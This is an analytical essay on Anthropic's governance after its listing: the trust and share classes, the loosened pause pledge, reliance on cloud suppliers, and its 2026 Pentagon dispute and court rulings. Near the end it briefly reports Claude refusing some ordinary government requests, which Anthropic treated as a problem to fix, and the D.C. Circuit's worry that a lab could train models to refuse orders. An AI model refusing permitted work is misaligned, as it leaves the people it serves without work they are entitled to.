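Before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let other shareholders override the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes agreed. Any way of dissolving the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of 7 October. The trust had apparently also signed a separate voting agreement, which might affect how it chooses directors and was not public either. loops thought the listing might make both documents public.

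The listing also changed the voting rights. Fortune reported in June, before the prospectus was public, that a supermajority of investors could overrule the trust. thezvi concludes from a close reading of the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can do so. The two accounts may well describe the same failsafe before and after the founders received their special share.

If a vote to override the trust counts Class F at its usual 50.1%, outside investors could never reach a supermajority without the founders, because all the Class A stock adds up to only 49.9%. The founders could not reach a high threshold alone, so they would need allies. Employees are the obvious ones, since Class E exists only to vote on a few special matters, which, on thezvi's reading, include the fate of the trust.

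Most likely, then, the founders and employees can override the trust if they act together, but investors cannot do so on their own. How well the trust is protected depends on the majority required. Popular founders could probably win over a narrow majority of employees within days, but if nearly all employees must agree, a few dozen determined safety researchers might be able to block the override.

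Anthropic's employees may have a legal way to overturn a CEO's dismissal, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 by threatening to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he and the other founders could ask the staff to join them in overruling the trust, and nobody would have to resign. That would be more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, and it would make the dismissal even less likely to last. It may also help Anthropic assure investors that it won't repeat OpenAI's crisis.

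Class E reduces one of the problems at OpenAI, where many employees had a pending share sale to protect. According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes have therefore given up the most money. They might still want a high share price to benefit the causes they support, and the pledge doesn't affect their loyalty to the founders.

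Class E and Class F expire together, ending the founders' and employees' special votes, while the Class T share has no expiry date. Class A holders would then elect the remaining directors, and Anthropic's planned staggered board would take effect. The trust should therefore be strongest after most of the founders have gone. thezvi expects that to happen well after the date by which Anthropic anticipates transformative AI, in which case the trust would be weakest when it faces the decisions it was meant for.

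### What guards against the founders

Anthropic's prospectus calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Readers who agree will see little need to protect Anthropic from them, but the main protection for those who doubt it is the trust, which the founders can influence in several ways.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and its chief executive still has a right to give his views on new ones. He does not choose them, but trustees who depend on the company's goodwill for information may be reluctant to appoint someone he strongly opposes. The trust was supposed to make the board more independent, but its power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This exempts Anthropic from having only independent directors on the committee that nominates directors, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

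Anthropic also has some real checks. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of the audit and compensation committees. Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust, make up a safety and risk committee. Seven people share power, so a founder who wanted to do something reckless would have to persuade three others, a stronger constraint than Elon Musk faces at xAI.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the OpenAI directors who used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned as chief executive within days. They wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-regulation ends up unenforceable without outside oversight, especially when so much profit is at stake, and that governments must play an active part.

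### The pledge to pause

A change to Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026 gives some evidence of what the trust does when the company wants to loosen a commitment. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion. The policy set safety levels for increasingly capable models, and Anthropic wrote that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models outran the safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that employees told a longtime critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he could hear the sirens safely.

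The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied instead on safety roadmaps and reports about the risks of Anthropic's models.

The exception for competitors reflects a long-held view at Anthropic. According to Morley and his co-authors, the founders believed in 2023 that the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. If that is right, a lab that pauses while others continue gives up its influence and makes nobody safer. *The Trust* adds, more practically, that a fixed ceiling gives a company a reason to misreport how close a model is to it.

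Both arguments have some force, but the original pledge was valuable mainly because it didn't depend on what competitors did. A lab at the frontier will usually have a close competitor, so a promise to pause only if it has a significant lead may never apply. Anthropic's employees had compared the policy to the ropes that held Ulysses, who ordered his crew not to untie him even if he asked.

It is unclear what part the trustees played in the decision. If the date *The Trust* gives for their board majority is right, they gained it seven weeks too late to outvote the other directors in February. They could not have vetoed the new policy in any case, because their main power is to choose directors. From April they could have looked for directors who would restore the pledge, but nothing of the kind had happened by October, and thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. The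 trustees may simply have agreed with management, as a thoughtful person who cared about the mission could. If so, outsiders can learn little from the episode about whether the trust could stop the founders from doing something it opposed.

Competition was enough to cause this change, without any single investor or government having to demand it. The trust offers no protection against that pressure, because although it can replace the people who run Anthropic, their successors would face the same competitors.

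On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei wrote a message, quoted by Hindustan Times, that sounds much like the old pledge. He promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He did not mention competitors. The prospectus is probably a better guide to what the company will do, because lawyers checked it and investors can sue if it misleads them.

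### What guards against a state that presses the founders

Anthropic's protections against investors also help it resist governments a little. When a company loses business by refusing an official demand, its shareholders may press it to settle, as they could have done during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's public shareholders can complain and sell, but they can't replace the directors, so the founders can hold out longer than most executives.

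The same concentration of votes makes the founders easier to pressure. A government that wanted to change the company's course could start with four people named in the prospectus instead of having to persuade thousands of shareholders, and it can reward or intimidate them in ways no investor can.

The trust might strengthen or weaken Anthropic's resistance to government pressure. Its stated purpose is to benefit humanity, which gives the trustees a reason to object if a government wants to use Anthropic's models in ways that harm people in other countries. But several of those involved have close ties to the US government. Fontaine once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy, Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security, and Liddell worked in the White House. Such people are better placed than most to tell a reasonable security request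 from a pretext, but they may also be more inclined to agree to what the government asks.

A state could try to obtain the Class T share, since its holder can choose most of the board. Anthropic has considered the possibility that someone not bound by its mission might obtain the share. According to The Standard (2026), directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, and a government would presumably pick directors who shared its view of the public benefit.

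Quiet government pressure on Anthropic is more likely than a seizure of the company, and harder for the trust to deal with. The trustees could remove directors who gave in to an improper demand, but only if they found out about it. If the demand were classified, Anthropic might not be allowed to tell trustees without security clearances.

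## Cloud contracts and investments that tie labs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Amazon has no votes, board seat or board observer at Anthropic, according to the company's prospectus as reported in Mint's *Explained*. But Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models partly on Amazon's computers. Google and Microsoft also supply it with computing power, and all three companies invest in Anthropic, sell Claude to their own customers and develop competing AI models. A supplier in that position can influence a lab without having votes, and sometimes without making any request.

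### How suppliers gain influence

Under a minimum-spend contract, a lab promises to buy a fixed amount of computing over several years. If Anthropic spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay the difference, and its contract with Amazon has similar terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. A lab that holds back a model for safety reasons loses revenue but still owes the minimum. It can use the spare computers for work such as safety research, but that work doesn't bring in revenue to cover the payment.

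Suppliers also decide who gets scarce chips first. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. When it runs short, it must buy capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price. A $5 billion charge for short-term capacity largely explains its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), which cites Reuters. A cloud provider could therefore hold a lab back without openly threatening it, by delivering late or giving its newest chips to its own researchers.

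Some of the investors' money arrives in instalments, the arrangement that Gad Weiss worried about. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Google has committed another $20 billion that depends on performance targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) says that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. The reported conditions all reward growth rather than caution.

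The cloud providers are also Anthropic's main sales channel, bringing in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. The fee came to about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, according to a Reuters calculation reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The providers also see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own models. An exclusive distributor, as Microsoft was for OpenAI until April 2026, has more power because the lab cannot take its products elsewhere. A supplier with early access to a lab's models also learns what a rival can do.

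### What Anthropic owes

According to the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic had committed to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft, regardless of how much it uses their services. In the public version of 26 October, the minimum owed to Google had risen to $114.5 billion and the minimum owed to Microsoft to $44.9 billion.

News reports have given much larger totals for Anthropic's commitments. These totals differ mainly because the contracts kept growing and reporters counted different ones. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, counted cloud contracts. Reuters also counted chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, a chip designer. Tom's Hardware added up the nine largest deals in the October prospectus, and Anthropic gave its own total in an amendment on 2 November.

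| Reported total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $253 billion | September minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $269 billion | The same three minimums in October |
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements in a draft prospectus, apparently without Broadcom's leases |
| $518 billion | Six partners in September: the three cloud providers, Broadcom, xAI and AMD |
| $782–807 billion | Nine deals in October, some at their maximum or estimated value |
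| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in November |

Adding $161.2 billion for Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI and about $20 billion for AMD to the three September minimums gives $518.2 billion, which matches the $518 billion figure.

Reconciling Tom's Hardware's total with Anthropic's takes some guesswork. The Tom's Hardware figure includes $145–170 billion for AMD's chips and for future deliveries of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Neither deal has a fixed price. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the $895.4 billion leaves out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, which are probably the same deals. Without them, Tom's Hardware's list comes to $637 billion. The other $258 billion or so of Anthropic's total must come from leases and contracts that the October prospectus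 did not describe in detail, or that Anthropic had not yet signed.

Anthropic might never pay the full amount. According to AdValorem, about $213.8 billion of it is for deals that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves roughly $682 billion.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

If Anthropic spread the October minimums evenly over each contract, it would owe Google $15.7 billion a year, Amazon $11 billion and Microsoft $6.9 billion, or about $34 billion altogether. That is almost all of its $35 billion revenue in the 12 months to September 2026, but fast revenue growth has already made this comparison out of date. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, and the minimums would take half of that. The full $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the same rate.

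Anthropic also held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, nearly all the money it had ever raised. The stock market listing brought in about $79.4 billion, by Hindustan Times' figures, and the private sale of shares to suppliers another $26 billion. The total is about $237 billion, ignoring what it earned, spent or borrowed between July and the listing.

Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the 12 months from 30 September 2026. Its cash would cover that more than three times over, so suppliers are unlikely to be able to exploit a shortage of money at Anthropic in 2027. Later payments look harder to meet, because Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Unless it raises much more money, it can make those payments only if customers keep buying more, which they will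 probably do only if its models keep up with its competitors'.

Anthropic could therefore afford to stop releasing new models for six months. Even if all revenue stopped, which it wouldn't, the minimum payments on its three cloud contracts for those months would total about $17 billion. Falling behind for several years would be much more dangerous, and the contracts give Anthropic's managers a strong reason to avoid it, whatever its trustees think about how fast the company should move.

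Broadcom is also a lender. According to Rijo, $42 billion of notes help pay Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Such debt is easy to manage while a company is growing, but it gives the lender more influence if the company stops growing.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it has published no prospectus. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), from the little-known tracker AIStockWire, lists $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts for computing power, at face value. That total includes about $300 billion with the software and cloud company Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the tracker's figures imply about $138 billion with Amazon. Together, these three suppliers account for 94% of the total. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no publicly known cancellation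 terms.

OpenAI made the Azure commitment as part of its October 2025 restructuring. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI wanted to depend less on Microsoft, but it had to promise Microsoft a very large amount of business before it could buy freely from others.

Sam Altman wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His total is nearly twice the tracker's, presumably because it included plans that were not yet firm contracts. The signed contracts alone equal more than 36 years of revenue at $20 billion a year, or about 12 years if revenue has tripled since then. Anthropic's contracts on the same tracker come to $671.5 billion, or about ten years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

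OpenAI also expects to need far more outside money. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its computing would cost about $600 billion, then raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation. It also projected in July that it would use up $278 billion in cash. If both July figures cover the same years, customers would pay for at least two-thirds of the computing, and OpenAI would need to draw the $278 billion from its reserves, investors and lenders. Premise 2 of the steering argument, that funders gain leverage over labs, therefore looks stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic, although OpenAI's nonprofit has firmer legal powers than Anthropic's trust.

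### Why suppliers need the labs too

A cloud provider that pressed a lab too hard could lose one of its largest customers. According to AIStockWire's tracker, Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with the two labs, and all $300 billion of Oracle's contracts are with OpenAI. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) generally describes the suppliers as having the stronger position, but notes that they must first build or buy the capacity and bear the risk of cost overruns.

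Amazon and Google also have stakes in Anthropic to protect. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of non-voting shares at the listing, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?*. Microsoft bought $1 billion.

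Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. The caps therefore do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants a larger stake. They may matter more to the investors, who have reason to avoid appearing to control a competitor.

In many of these deals, the lab also agrees to buy from its investor. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, while Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in it (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). Critics call such deals circular. They give both sides a reason to keep the relationship going, but the supplier can usually survive without the lab more easily than the lab can survive without the supplier.

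Anthropic also avoids relying on any one company. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Claude was the first frontier model on all three of the largest clouds, according to an announcement published by its investor GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. This gives it an alternative if one supplier becomes difficult. But the same announcement calls Amazon the company's primary cloud provider and training partner. The prospectus says that moving work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make Anthropic's computing less efficient.

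Anthropic is also less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. Broadcom's leases, the Google contract and the future TPU deliveries all involve chips that Google designs, and together they come to $401–426 billion, slightly more than half of Tom's Hardware's total. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most leading AI chips, and Anthropic says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

Contract terms that limit a lab's freedom can also protect it. Neither side can end the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults, so Broadcom cannot threaten to cancel them. The most flexible of the big contracts is with SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and could cost up to $120.5 billion. From early 2027, either party can cancel it on 90 days' notice. That lets Anthropic drop capacity it no longer needs, but it also lets the owner of a competing lab withdraw about $3.1 billion worth of computing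 a month. Anthropic would then have to replace that capacity in a market where it already struggles to buy enough.

Suppliers and labs therefore each have good reasons not to ruin the other. This offers some protection against crude threats but less against pressure to grow, because growth benefits the supplier, the investor and the lab's own managers.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. The FTC's January 2025 staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, found that the cloud providers had received substantial equity and, in some cases, shares of revenue, as well as certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The labs had to spend a large part of the money they received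 on the investor's cloud.

The report raised three concerns about competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled staff, make it costlier for a lab to change provider, and give cloud providers technical and business information that nobody else has. The FTC staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. They were studying competition, so the report doesn't address whether the deals made models less safe.

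Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnerships amounted to mergers. Its decisions depended on the details of each case:

- Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024: Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small for the CMA to have jurisdiction, so it did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had.
- Google and Anthropic, November 2024: Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law recognises.
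- Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025: Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, but had not since moved up to actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

The Microsoft decision is the clearest official statement that a partner without votes can influence a frontier lab's policy, but it left that influence in place. The Google decision came before Anthropic's largest contracts with Google, and the CMA might decide differently under the present terms. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ties to the cloud providers have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more.

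The CMA also decided in September 2024 that it counted as a merger when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI lab, and licensed its technology. It cleared the deal because it saw no serious harm to competition. If Microsoft had gone through with its November 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff, regulators might have reviewed that as well, but probably too late to help OpenAI's board.

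In its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department at first proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic opposed the idea, and the department dropped it in March 2025. A lab that needs an investor's money may therefore defend that investor against authorities trying to reduce the investor's power.

### Whether a supplier has changed a lab's decision

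There is very little public evidence that a supplier has made a lab change a decision about safety, release or research, and there appears to be no documented case involving Amazon, Google or Nvidia. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners' overlapping roles "could give rise to conflicts of interest" and affect its access to computing, but the reporting on the prospectus describes no occasion when they did. Investors can sue a company that describes a problem as only a possibility after it has already happened, so the wording is mild evidence that no serious conflict has occurred. Anthropic also disclosed a month-long pause in AI training in the prospectus, according to a headline in Hindustan Times, so the payments have not stopped it from pausing briefly.

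In the best-documented cases, Microsoft acted on its own in using OpenAI's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into its Bing search engine because the model needed more training. Microsoft went ahead, and the chatbot gave some users bizarre and hostile answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had earlier tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

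Microsoft already had the model in both cases, so it didn't need to change OpenAI's mind. A lab's release rules bind only the lab, unless its contracts bind its partners too. This supports the steering argument, though the episodes are old and involved an unusually close partnership.

Microsoft's contract may also have stopped OpenAI from acquiring a company. OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed in July 2025. Press reports said OpenAI did not want Microsoft to gain rights to Windsurf's technology under their existing agreement. The episode shows how a contract can limit a lab's choices years after it signs, although this decision was about business rather than safety.

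Influence over research is more plausible and harder to detect. In 2025, Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to work together to adapt Nvidia's chips to Claude's needs and make Claude run efficiently. Engineers design for the machines they have, so a supplier can affect which methods a lab finds cheap enough to try, even if it has no interest in the lab's mission.

Outsiders would struggle to notice most of this. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 financial or supply relationships, only four of which appeared by name on both sides. Even among those four, Amazon and Anthropic reported values for the same notes that differed by $15.7 billion. Neither company has to report that a chip delivery arrived a month late, or why.

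## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments can pressure a lab much harder and more openly than cloud providers have. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused. President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then tried to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every business that supplies the military. By late November Anthropic had kept both limits but lost its Pentagon contracts. It had also won one lawsuit and lost another.

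### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The fullest public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that attack without a person making the decision.

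Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no way to detect or stop a breach of those limits.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace all the restrictions on Claude's use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Meanwhile, Dario Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

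Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

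### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide how the military could use its AI, and this objection did not depend on wanting the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as WFMD reported. Unlike Amodei, the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that writes the laws they must follow are elected. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

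The Pentagon also had practical reasons. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as a concession, but an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. And if an AI lab may set conditions on how the military fights, the makers of its engines and satellites may too, and commanders would have to keep track of hundreds of private policies. The Pentagon was especially vulnerable because it relied on Anthropic alone for some of this work. "We were single-threaded on one vendor," Michael said in May, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

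Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. It had tested Claude and did not think the model was reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Anthropic probably knew Claude's weaknesses better than anyone, and warning the Pentagon about them was not making military policy.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. For instance, AI could combine scattered, lawfully gathered information about millions of people into detailed profiles, which would once have required too many analysts to be practical. A promise to obey laws written without AI in mind would not protect Americans from that. Anthropic also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they couldn't agree.

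The technical argument may not last, since a later Claude could be reliable enough. The surveillance argument will last longer, but the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should fill gaps in the law. Anthropic's position is stronger on the narrower question of what should happen when a buyer and a seller disagree. The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but much less reason to punish the company for insisting on them.

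### The orders of 27 February

In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

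That last sentence was a far greater threat to Anthropic than losing a contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on their computers. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A government can therefore use a lab's dependence on its suppliers (premise 2 of the steering argument) to put pressure on the lab without supplying anything itself.

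Civilian agencies began to comply the same day, before the formal paperwork was written. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo on the danger that Anthropic posed, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation. Later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The Pentagon also kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC.

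### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have forced Anthropic to sell Claude to the government, whereas a supply-chain designation stops the government from buying it. The reach of the Act's power to impose priority orders would have depended on what the government ordered.

The government could most easily have defended an order for the version of Claude it already used, because Anthropic already made that product and sold it to the government. It would have been harder to defend an order that removed Anthropic's conditions. Commerce Department regulations generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its bans on the two uses were such terms. The government could have replied that the Act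 would be useless if a company could escape it through a clause in its contracts.

An order to retrain Claude to do tasks it had refused would have been more doubtful. The same regulations generally let a supplier decline an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic didn't sell a model like that. Anthropic might also have objected on free-speech grounds to the government dictating what its model writes. Retraining also requires skilled researchers, who could resign instead of doing it.

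The government never carried out the threat against Anthropic, so the courts did not have to decide any of this. Lin still treated the threat as evidence against the government, reasoning that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a military that relies heavily on a supplier it distrusts might sincerely believe both.

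### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and Section 4713 of Title 41. The differences between them largely explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law about attacks on military computer systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
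| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude the supplier from sensitive national-security systems | Exclude the supplier from its contracts and subcontracts |
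| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost 2–1, 25 September |

Neither statute authorised everything in the orders of 27 February. Section 3252 gives the defence secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over companies whose work does not involve the sensitive systems. Under Section 4713, a contractor may have to exclude Claude from its Pentagon work but can generally still use it for unrelated business, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. That duty begins only when a Pentagon contracting officer gives written directions.

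### The ruling in California

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, less than a month after the orders, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the government from enforcing Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and hire another company. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay, so the injunction stayed in force while the case went on.

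In the final ruling, on 27 August, Lin found for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The most important part concerned the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public comments about military AI were a substantial reason for the orders. The government then had to show that it would have issued the same orders without those comments.

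The government's best argument was that the orders came only after Anthropic refused a contract term, even though Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would be odd if it wanted to punish the company for them.

Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and might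 have quietly reached a deal with it afterwards.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the penalties without explaining their basis or giving the company a chance to respond. A response might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic had no access to the copies the military was running, and the government did not dispute this in court. It argued instead that AI models are too opaque to inspect fully, and that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with future versions. Lin replied that competitors' models were equally opaque, and that the Pentagon tested every new version before using it.

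The judge held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage by adversaries and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not explained, as the law requires, why milder measures wouldn't work. The government conceded that the order for military contractors to end all business with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

Lin permanently blocked the designation, MeriTalk reported. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, as well as its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing.

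### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic had much less success in the D.C. Circuit, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while they considered it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The refusal left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with the rest of the government.

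Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. They held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. On this reading, Anthropic posed a risk simply because it trained Claude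 and could train it in ways that made it refuse orders.

The majority relied on two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. According to Lin's ruling, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the other incident, according to Steptoe, Anthropic asserted that a possible Pentagon operation would breach Claude's terms of use. In Lin's milder account, one unnamed executive "questioned" a use of Claude, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection. Neither incident shows that Claude failed during a military operation, though the court needed only a reasonable fear that it might.

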